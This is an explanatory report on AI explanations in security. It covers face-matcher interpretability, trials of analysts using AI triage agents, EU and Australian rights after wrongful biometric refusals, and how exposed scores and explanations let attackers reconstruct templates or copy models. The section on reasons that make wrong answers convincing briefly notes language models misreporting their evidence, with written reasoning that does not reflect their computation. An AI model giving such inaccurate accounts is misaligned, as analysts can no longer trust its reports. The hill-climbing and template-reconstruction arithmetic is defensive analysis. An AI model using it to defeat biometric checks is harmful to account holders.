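The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, rather than opaque models with post-hoc explanations. A simplified account of a complicated model will be wrong in some cases. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it describes the whole model. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues add in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) that heat maps often look similar for right and wrong answers.

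Their alternative is a face matcher whose score divides into parts. It computes a separate embedding for each of K overlapping patches and averages them to represent the face. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the patch embeddings of two pictures, the top of the cosine similarity becomes:

(1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)

With 33 patches, the score is a sum of 1,089 contributions, one for each pair of patches, so no separate method has to estimate them. The matcher produces its score and heat map in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, while one post-hoc method needed 61 seconds because it ran the matcher 2,260 times.

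This transparency did not reduce accuracy. Across seven test collections, average accuracy was 95.0% to 95.2% with small patches and 95.5% to 95.7% with larger patches, compared with 95.1% for an ArcFace model trained on the same data. However, the tests used research photographs, and Ozturk and colleagues do not report the FNMR at the low FMR a bank would use.

The contributions also show only where two faces are similar. Each patch still passes through a deep network, so what the network found in it remains unknown. The patch pairs can also be hard to interpret. When a frontal and a profile picture showed the same person, only 20% of patches were most similar to the patch in the same position.

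*AlignFace* (2026) instead builds a similarity score from named attributes. Its estimates of eyebrow thickness and face shape correlate with measurements of the face at 0.92 and 0.93. Such a score is much easier to explain, but a matcher limited to named attributes could miss unnamed details that distinguish people.

Others argue that measured reliability matters more than explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. By the same logic, a bank should choose the matcher and liveness check with the lowest error rates in independent tests. Explaining a model's decisions does not prevent it from accepting impostors, and a sensible-looking heat map may give staff unjustified confidence in a poor model.

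But a test covers only the conditions and attacks that its designers included. Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security in all four systems they examined, including two whose accuracies of 98.0% and 99.4% did not reveal the problem. Even imperfect explanations, such as heat maps, can therefore help developers decide what to test next, and a new test can confirm or refute the explanation.

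For face matches and liveness checks, reliability should take priority over interpretability. The service can confirm that someone owns the account in another way, such as with a key on the owner's device. A wrongly refused owner can use that method without knowing why the matcher failed. An interpretable matcher is still preferable if it makes no more errors under the same conditions.

The case for interpretable models is stronger for risk scores because their features already have names. Wiefling and colleagues found that a risk score needs only a few signals, so a service can often use a formula that its staff can read. The explanation is then the calculation that produced the decision, so nobody has to test whether it matches how the model decided.

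## Do explanations help security analysts decide better?

An explanation is useful to a security analyst only if it leads to better decisions, and researchers have hardly tested whether it does. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 analysts. Those who saw the agent's verdicts and reasons raised fewer false alarms. But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of them missed the attack, compared with 17% of analysts working without the agent.

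### An analyst's shift

Junior analysts usually see an alert first. They can dismiss it as harmless, escalate it to a more experienced colleague, or block the activity, for example by disconnecting a computer. Dismissing a real attack leaves the attacker inside the system, and blocking harmless activity can stop other people's work.

Measured counts of alerts per shift are hard to find. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a vendor's report of hundreds to thousands in large companies. Analysts in Bono's trial took about two minutes per email. At that pace, one analyst could judge 240 alerts in eight hours without a break, and 1,000 alerts would need more than four analysts.

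Analysts dismiss nearly all the alerts they review. In one large security operations centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, consistent with the false-alarm arithmetic described earlier. At that rate, an analyst who judged 240 alerts per shift would see a true attack about once every 42 shifts, or roughly every two months.

*99% False Positives* (2022), by Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues, is a qualitative study of how analysts see this problem, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts felt their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alarms, an effect known as alert fatigue. They coped by suppressing whole types of alert, skimming alerts by severity or relying too much on the tool's severity score, and a skilled attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots.

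### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Analysts over-rely on a tool when they accept its output even though it is wrong. They may block a harmless login because the tool flagged it, or overlook an attack because the tool raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. Analysts can also under-rely on a tool by rejecting correct output, often after a run of false alarms.

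A fair trial must include some cases where the tool is wrong. If it were always right, participants who trusted it blindly would get a perfect score.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was much easier than doing the task alone. An analyst may be able to check a reason in seconds if it links to a particular log entry, but a reason such as "unusual behaviour" gives them nothing to look up. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, although it can make experienced analysts too distrustful.

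### A trial with planted mistakes

Each analyst in Bono's trial sorted 25 emails, five malicious and 20 harmless. One group of 52 worked without the agent, while another of 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue, a false alarm and a missed attack, with reasons that supported the wrong verdicts.

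| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | Called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | Called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "not malicious" | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts had a clear effect, while the differences for "malicious" verdicts could be due to chance. At these rates, analysts would find about four of the five attacks with or without the agent, but with it they would raise about three false alarms instead of seven.

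Analysts often had good reason to follow the agent, so over-reliance can come from sensible use of a tool that is usually right. They knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email. If the agent judged an email not malicious and analysts had no other evidence, calling it malicious would earn 0.2 points on average (0.05 × 4), compared with 0.95 for calling it harmless.

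The trial does not show how much the reasons mattered, because the analysts received them together with the verdicts. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI had sorted them. From this comparison, Bono attributes 78% to 87% of the productivity gain to leaving out the emails the agent cleared, and the remaining 13% to 22% to its verdicts and reasons combined.

Those productivity figures assume that analysts never check the emails the agent clears, which is how the product works. Bono sees little benefit in checking them, because analysts usually agree with the agent. Yet when analysts did check, they caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent missed 20 of 100 attacks, checking the cleared emails would catch about 11 of them. However, checking the 20 cleared emails in each queue took more than half an hour.

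### Written reasons, confidence bars and counterfactuals

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. The confidence display showed the AI's certainty as a bar, and the written reasons were two or three sentences long. Counterfactuals described a change that would have lowered the alert's priority, such as the address not being on a list of known threats. The mixed version showed a confidence bar with written reasons that participants could open beneath it.

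| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Mixed | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, but participants could use them to test the AI's logic. Participants read written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The four-point gap between the mixed version and counterfactuals was not statistically significant.

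Every version included some explanation, so the study cannot show whether explaining is better than not explaining. Rajhans's "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire that measured how much people trusted the tool, not whether that trust was justified. The results also do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they do not measure over-reliance.

### Help with what to look at

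An assistant can also suggest which evidence to examine without recommending an answer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one for network alerts, which can come with dozens of measurements. The assistant learned from simulated analysts which groups of measurements, such as packet counts, were worth examining. SHAP, which divides a score among its inputs, showed how each measurement counted for or against each type of attack.

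The 13 participants were not security analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detector before. They classified four alerts in each condition:

| Condition | Correct | Time per alert | Confidence in own answers | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with all measurements | 65.4% | 187 s | 79.9% | 5.23 |
| One-off help, with selected measurements only | 86.5% | 142 s | 84.6% | 4.95 |
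| Repeated help, with a choice of measurements | 65.4% | 183 s | 79.6% | 4.94 |

One-off help raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, a false alarm that the underlying classifier was also unsure about. All 13 participants judged this kind of alert wrongly without help.

With repeated help, all 13 participants got that kind of alert wrong again. They could switch between the selected measurements and the full set, and on hard alerts the two views could suggest different answers. This condition always came last, so tiredness may also have lowered the scores.

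The gain probably came from seeing less information, not from the explanations. Participants working "alone" also rated how much they used and trusted the explanations, so that condition apparently included explanations too. They trusted the explanations slightly more in that condition than with one-off help, although they were much less accurate. Singh and colleagues plan further studies with professional analysts, who may handle the full set of measurements better.

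### Reasons that make wrong answers convincing

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. An analyst with no time to investigate is in a similar position. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The reported rates imply these results:

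| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and reasons for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and reasons for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasons in favour of an answer persuade people without informing them. The figures only partly support this. One-sided reasons led people to accept more wrong answers, but increased their acceptance of right answers more, so overall accuracy rose slightly. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when given reasons both for and against. With about 200 judgments per condition, differences of five or six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

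Earlier studies they cite had similar results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. In another study, explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

A written explanation may also be unrelated to how a detector reached its score. Suppose a detector flags a login because of the browser version. A language model that receives only the alert might write that the login came from an unusual country, because that is a common reason for suspicion. Even if the login did come from an unusual country, that is not why the detector flagged it.

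The planted mistakes in Bono's trial show how easily this can happen. Bono paired a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 with the reasons the agent had given for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Those reasons did not obviously conflict with the malicious email.

Giving the language model the detector's feature weights would tie its explanation more closely to the detector's decision. It could still misreport the weights, as the language model that judged blowing sounds misreported its evidence. Even if the language model makes the decision itself, its written reasoning may not reflect its internal computation. Analysts should therefore be able to open the log entries behind each statement.

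### PROVEX: from an alert to a chain of events

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from the intrusion detector KAIROS by pointing to particular events on a computer. KAIROS represents programs, files and network connections as points in a graph, and events as arrows between them. It predicts each event's type from the computer's earlier activity. A poor prediction means the event is unusual, and KAIROS raises an alert if enough unusual activity accumulates over one or more 15-minute periods.

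The test used a recorded attack from April 2018, in which an intruder used a web server to run commands. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 exceeded the threshold for unusual activity, far too many to read during an investigation. PROVEX takes the 25 most unusual events in each period and estimates which arrows influenced KAIROS most. The researchers then removed arrows one at a time to see whether the alert would remain:

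| Event | Importance (0–1) | Change in anomaly score if removed | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a command shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell accesses a program file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service writes to its log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler accesses a temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

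A web server that starts a command shell is a serious warning sign, because an intruder may be using the server to run commands. The next two events show the analyst which file and outside address to investigate. The removal test is good evidence that the explanation is faithful to KAIROS.

The evidence that it helps analysts is much weaker. It consists of a qualitative case study of this one attack, the researchers' own analysis and feedback from peers. The researchers ran no formal user study and have not finished the dashboard that would show analysts the results. They also knew what the attack was beforehand, so they could recognise the right events more easily than an analyst facing a new alert.

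A faithful explanation can also make a false alarm look justified. After the attack, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance work, and PROVEX correctly showed which events had looked unusual. An analyst who recognised the maintenance could quickly dismiss the alert, but one who did not might take the highlighted events as proof of an attack.

### Why centres do not use explanations, and what analysts ask for

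Ndichu and colleagues report three persistent barriers. Explanation tools connect poorly with the software analysts already use, their output does not match the concepts analysts work with, and they slow down live investigations. An importance score of 0.85 is little help to an analyst who needs to know whether an intruder has stolen data. PROVEX partly addresses this mismatch by converting internal numbers into program and file names, but producing its explanation can take tens of seconds.

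The survey proposes a way to check whether such a delay is worthwhile:

speed ratio = time without AI ÷ (AI's running time + checking its output + switching between tools + remaining work)

Suppose an investigation normally takes 180 seconds. With AI, the four parts take 30, 60, 20 and 90 seconds, or 200 in total. The ratio of normal time to time with AI is 0.9, so the AI slows the analyst down even though it halves the remaining work.

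Published results probably make AI assistance look better than it is. Only nine of the survey's 87 core studies used real alert data or tested a tool in operation, and researchers rarely publish results that show no benefit. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have measured how confidence displays and similar signals affect analysts' decisions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations centre staff, over-reliance on language models was a central concern.

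Analysts often lack context, such as who uses a computer, how important it is and what happened on it before the alert. They can also use the history of similar cases, including how colleagues resolved them, and suggestions for what to check next. In a ten-month field study that the survey describes, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31%, were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of evidence, not to make high-stakes decisions for them.

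Analysts can get some of this help without an explanation method. Other studies in the survey found that a clear investigation procedure and modest changes to the workflow made analysts more consistent. But context about an alert depends on the company's own records. Without an up-to-date list of the company's computers and their owners, an assistant cannot show the analyst whether an alert concerns a test machine or the payroll server.

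## What can a wrongly refused user be told, and what are they owed?

A service can usually tell a wrongly refused user which check failed and whether the picture was poor, but not why the matcher gave a low score. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. A newer right to an explanation, in the EU's AI Act, doesn't cover ordinary face and voice logins. Because an explanation doesn't restore access, most users also need another way to log in, and workers whose income depends on a face check need a quick human review.

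### How many genuine users does a check turn away?

A wrongly refused user usually sees only "try again", though the causes can be very different. The room may be dark, the photo on file may be old, or the matcher may work poorly on faces like theirs. The liveness check may have mistaken a real face for a fake, or a new phone may have raised the risk score.

In its 2025 test, DHS allowed liveness checks to flag up to 5% of genuine users as attacks (the BPCER). At that rate, a check would refuse 50,000 of every million genuine users on their first attempt. How many of them get in later depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, 125 in a million users (0.05³) fail three times in a row. If the check always fails the same people, 50,000 do. The real number is somewhere in between, because a second selfie in the same room with the same phone repeats most of the conditions that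 spoiled the first.

When attacks are rare, most flags can be false, as with cloned voices and security alerts. A service should therefore not treat one failed check as proof of fraud.

Frequent checks add to the problem. If a matcher refuses a courier 1% of the time and the courier takes one selfie on each of 250 working days, the chance of at least one refusal in the year is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

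This courier can expect two or three refusals a year, while a courier whom the matcher refuses 5% of the time can expect 12 or 13. A company that removes people after a fixed number of mismatches will therefore remove honest couriers more often if the matcher works poorly with their faces or phones.

### Whom do the systems refuse more often?

Grother found large gaps between men born in different regions in the rate of false matches, which let strangers in. These gaps do not show which groups a matcher wrongly refuses more often. A service needs the false non-match rate (FNMR) for each group to find that out. NIST publishes a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarises how both error rates vary by age, sex and race for the algorithms it tests. A service can use it to check its own matcher if the vendor submitted the same version.

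The matcher's version matters because matchers have improved. Grother charts algorithms from one developer, Rank One Computing, and shows that their false non-match rate (FNMR) fell from 2017 to 2026 with the false match rate held at one in a million. Grother also warns of the risk of using old algorithms. Someone refused by a service's old matcher might pass with a current one.

NIST's table covers the matcher but not the user's phone or the liveness check. A camera that underexposes dark skin can cause refusals, and in one DHS test, active liveness checks wrongly flagged older users more often. A system can therefore refuse one group more often even if its matcher works equally well on good photographs of everyone.

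### The courier with "continued mismatches"

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Couriers had to pass a face check to get work, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* reports that he had continual difficulties with the checks until the company removed him from the platform in 2021. Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him, says Uber Eats told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos.

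Manjang could not tell from that phrase whether the light, his phone, the photo on file or the software had caused the result, or whether a person had looked at the pictures. He learned more only by suing. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles drivers biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that he applied to amend his claim three times as Uber Eats revealed more about its process. The company said that humans were involved in the checks, but Manjang alleged that none had taken part in his.

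He filed the claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. As Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*, the company tried to have it thrown out. A judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum while the case was still in its preliminary stages, and the settlement was announced in March 2024. By then, Uber Eats had reinstated him. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he called the period "long and difficult".

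The case was settled, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. A better explanation of his own mismatches would not have answered that question either, because showing that a system refuses Black couriers more often than white ones requires comparing error rates across many couriers. Only the company or its supplier is likely to have that data.

A false refusal can also have consequences beyond the app that made it. In a 2021 London case, a misidentification on Uber Eats led Uber to close both a driver's delivery account and his separate account for carrying passengers, according to Computer Weekly. Biometric Update's *Biometric results prompting appealed Uber suspensions checked against themselves by TfL* reports that Transport for London, the city's licensing body, also revoked his private hire licence. A court found that he had not committed identity fraud. In the same article,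 James Farrar of the App Drivers & Couriers Union says that drivers can usually keep working during an appeal, but not if they are accused of fraud. A failed face check can easily look like fraud, so wrongly refused drivers may lose their income while they appeal.

### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

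Losing access to one's money or work for weeks probably has a significant enough effect, but a selfie check that fails once and succeeds on the second try probably does not. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which include biometrics used to identify someone. A company may base such a decision on sensitive data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

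In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

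The court ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex. It must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of the person's data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. For a profile like hers, the court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

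A bank could meet much of this standard for a face check without knowing what each number in an embedding means. It could explain that it compared the new selfie with the enrolment photo, that the similarity score was too low, and that the same selfie would have been accepted from a known device, if that is true. The formula for cosine similarity would not satisfy the court. A heat map or a fluent written reason might not either, because the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and explanations computed afterwards can get the cause wrong.

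A company cannot withhold an explanation simply because it involves trade secrets. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure could help someone in Manjang's position, since a court can examine data about other people that he could not see himself.

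The right can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer a better explanation or a better reason for withholding one. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still answering questions about what the company had to provide.

### Why the AI Act leaves out most logins

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, notes that Article 86 applies even if a human helped make the decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. The right covers nearly all the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

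The list of high-risk systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act includes some biometric systems but excludes those used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account and calling a bank's customer service as examples of uses that are not high-risk. The stated reason is that such verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights compared with systems that identify many people without their involvement. Annex III does not list login risk scores either.

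Some bank customers may therefore have no right to a reason under either law. If an employee makes the final decision after a failed face check, the GDPR's special rules for decisions made by software alone may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act can apply to decisions involving an employee, but it would not cover the face check. The customer can still request a copy of their personal data, which probably includes the match score.

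Workers may be better protected. Annex III also covers AI systems used to end a working relationship, and the European Commission's draft guidelines include permanent suspension of a platform worker's account. Long or frequent suspensions may also count. Under the draft, the Commission would consider the combined purpose of connected systems and treat a decision as the AI system's if a manager relies heavily on the output. A face check that leads to automatic removal could therefore be part of a high-risk system, although the same check at a bank would not be. A company could reply that its software only confirms identity, and the draft does not settle that dispute.

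The right in Article 86 also probably has little practical effect until December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the high-risk rules for Annex III, including those classification rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

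Even then, the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A delivery company that keeps an older face check unchanged might never owe its couriers an explanation under Article 86. The exemption for verification also looks stable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes.

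### A right to the account instead of a reason

Australian law deals with the remedy more directly. Drivers and couriers who work through apps can ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to rule that a company deactivated them unfairly. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), an Uber driver lost access in April 2025 and applied that same month. Uber later reactivated him voluntarily, but in September the tribunal still ordered his reactivation and told the parties to work out how much lost pay he should receive.

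In April 2026, the tribunal also ruled for Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats driver in Canberra. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that an automated process had removed him over a performance target, although he had met the target after his final warning. The tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate him and found that he should receive lost pay. The case did not involve a face check, but a courier removed after false mismatches would also need reactivation and lost pay.

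The GDPR offers less direct help. It lets a person contest an automated decision and claim compensation, but the challenge may fail, and an explanation alone does not help them pay their bills. The Australian law protects only certain platform workers, so it does not help a customer locked out of their bank account.

### Which response helps most?

A service can respond to a failed check in four ways:

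| Response | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "The picture was too dark" | The service measured the light and the user can move | The matcher or liveness check would have refused them anyway |
| "We could not confirm a match" | The service does not know the cause | The user has nothing to act on |
| Human review | The service must know who is present | The reviewer is slow, has only the same bad picture or defers to the software |
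| Another way to log in | The user has a second proof, such as a key on their phone | The user has lost it, or an impostor has it |

The studies described so far did not compare these responses directly, but their results help to show where each is useful. In the study by Howard and colleagues, a typical liveness check that wrongly flagged 1.4% of genuine users in office light would flag 5.4% in near darkness. If the people flagged in good light would also be flagged in the dark, about three quarters of the refusals in the dark come from the poor light:

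(5.4 − 1.4) ÷ 5.4 ≈ 74%

"The picture was too dark" would therefore be a good reason to give, and the software can measure brightness directly instead of estimating what influenced the model. Moving to a window would not help the remaining quarter. After one or two failures in good light, the service should stop attributing the failure to the picture and tell the user that the cause is unknown. More precise reasons may also help an impostor.

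How much human review helps a wrongly refused user depends on how the company carries it out. In 2021, Uber said it often sent disputed results to a panel of three people, and to a second panel if the first could not agree (Biometric Update, *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system*). Yet *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing* (Biometric Update) reports workers' claims that they had no way to appeal an AI error. Uber's description does not show how often its panels were right. Reviewers can also miss a matcher's false matches, as the experiment with untrained volunteers showed, so a second opinion on the same two photos may add little. A new picture in good light or a live video call would give the reviewer better evidence.

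For an ordinary login, the best remedy is another way to log in, because it works whatever caused the refusal. NIST's rules for government services require such an alternative. It must be about as secure as the face check, or impostors will use it instead.

A password or key is less useful for delivery work, because the company wants to know who is using the account, and a courier could give the phone and its passcode to someone else. Human review is the better choice for this reason. The reviewer should have the power to restore the account and lost pay. Unless there is other evidence of fraud, the courier should be able to keep working until the review is finished.

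## Does explaining decisions make a system easier to attack?

Explaining decisions can make a system easier to attack, mostly by reducing the number of attempts an attacker needs. The exact score is the simplest explanation and one of the most useful to an impostor. In a 2026 experiment on face matchers, an attacker could reconstruct a user's template from about 50 scores, but needed about 2,000 answers when shown only "yes" or "no". In another recent test, rankings of the features behind a decision gave attackers no advantage on average. A service can therefore explain a lot to people it has identified, as long as it tells unverified users little and limits their attempts.

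### What a score tells an impostor

An honest user can learn from a message such as "you scored 0.58 and needed 0.60" that a slightly better picture may work, but an impostor can use the same message to check whether the last change to a fake helped. In an attack called hill climbing, the attacker makes a small random change, submits the result, and keeps the change if the score rises or undoes it if the score falls. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) credits Soutar with the first such attack on a biometric system.

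In the earlier example, the template was (1, 2, 2), the threshold was 0.60 and a stranger's embedding of (2, −1, 2) scored 0.44. The stranger might proceed like this:

| Attempt | Embedding | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the third number | (2, −1, 1.5) | 0.37 | Undo |
| Raise the second number | (2, −0.5, 2) | 0.58 | Keep |
| Raise the first number | (2.5, −0.5, 2) | 0.57 | Undo |
| Raise the second number again | (2, 0, 2) | 0.71 | Accepted |

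If the system had answered only yes or no, the first three attempts would all have returned "no", and the attacker would not have known that the second one helped. With scores rounded to one decimal place, the first and third changes would have seemed to make no difference, though the attacker could respond by making larger changes. The survey *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024) reports that rounding stops many but not all hill-climbing attacks, and that it makes recognition less accurate.

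A hidden score can also leak through response time. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (2018) describes a fingerprint matcher that took longer, on average, to calculate higher scores, so an attacker could learn something about the score by timing the response.

### From answers to the whole template

Attackers can use scores more efficiently than by hill climbing. With cosine similarity, each score gives the attacker one equation about the template. In the three-number example, the test embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) score 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which is the template scaled to a length of 1. Recovering a template of 512 numbers this way would take 512 scores, but an attacker who knows how real faces vary can choose more informative tests.

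Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, also recovered templates from yes-or-no answers. The attacker first needs one embedding that the system accepts, which takes 1/FMR attempts on average, where FMR is the false match rate. They then search between accepted and refused embeddings, halving the gap each time, until they reach the border where the score equals the threshold. Each border point takes 20 attempts and gives one equation:

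attempts = 1/FMR + 20 × 512

At an FMR of 0.1%, this comes to 1,000 + 10,240 = 11,240 attempts. An image generator that restricts the search to plausible faces reduces the number of equations needed. To recover a template with an error below 1%, the methods needed roughly these numbers of attempts:

| Answer from the system | Method | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Hill climbing | More than 500 |
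| Exact score | Equations from well-chosen tests | About 50 |
| Yes or no | Equations alone | More than 10,000 |
| Yes or no | Equations and a face generator | About 2,000 |

Encrypting the stored template does not prevent this, because the attacker uses only the system's answers. However, the experiment let the attacker send embeddings straight to the matcher, whereas an app normally accepts only pictures. The FMRs of 1% and 0.1% were also lenient. At an FMR of one in a million, finding the first accepted embedding would take a million attempts on average. The attacker could then already log in, and would use the remaining attempts to recover the template for use elsewhere.

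A limit on attempts slows all these methods. At five attempts a day, the 50-score attack would take 10 days, the 2,000-answer attack more than a year, and 10,240 answers more than five years. Hiding the score and limiting attempts therefore work much better together than either does alone.

### Copying a model from its explanations

An attacker may want a copy of the whole model instead of one template, because they can test fakes on the copy as often as they like without being detected. They can then try the best ones on the real system.

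Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* why explanations can help an attacker copy a model. Many heat maps are based on the model's gradient. If a risk score is 30 × (new device) + 40 × (new country), its gradient is (30, 40), so a single explanation reveals the whole formula. They proved that the number of gradient queries needed to reconstruct a network with one hidden layer of h units grows roughly as h log h and does not depend on the number of inputs.

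They also trained copies of image classifiers. For a small network that read handwritten digits, training a copy to 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. These results are eight years old and concern a hypothetical service that returns gradients for any picture a user submits.

More recent work has examined the explanations that services might realistically give. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (not the mobile authentication paper with the same short title), covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It describes how Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations, which could threaten a risk score built from trees. But the attack needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker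 chooses. Deployed services rarely offer this, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The review also notes that many studies change the attack method when they add explanations, so they do not show how much the explanations contributed. Magara and colleagues separated the two effects by taking an existing attack that uses LIME or SHAP to choose which features to change in the next query, and replacing the explanation's ranking with a random choice. They tested five kinds of model on six tabular datasets, the form of data that most risk scores use, and measured how often the copy agreed with the original.

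SHAP's ranking changed agreement by −0.16 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35, so it gave no overall advantage. LIME's ranking did no better. LIME also reveals the boundaries of the ranges it sorts each number into, and these raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. By default, though, the boundaries come from the spread of the background data, not from the model. Attackers who calculated boundaries from their own data did just as well, unless that data lacked most of the classes the model could predict.

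The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations. Its copies agreed with the originals 3.8 percentage points more often than those of the explanation-guided attack, although it did worse on data made up only of categories. In both attacks, the attacker received the model's probabilities and knew its type, which a login page would not normally reveal.

### Explanations that attackers compute themselves

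An attacker can also run an explanation method on their own model, even if the service explains nothing. In *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018) trained a substitute model on the answers of systems that replied only yes or no, then used LIME on the substitute to identify which features to alter.

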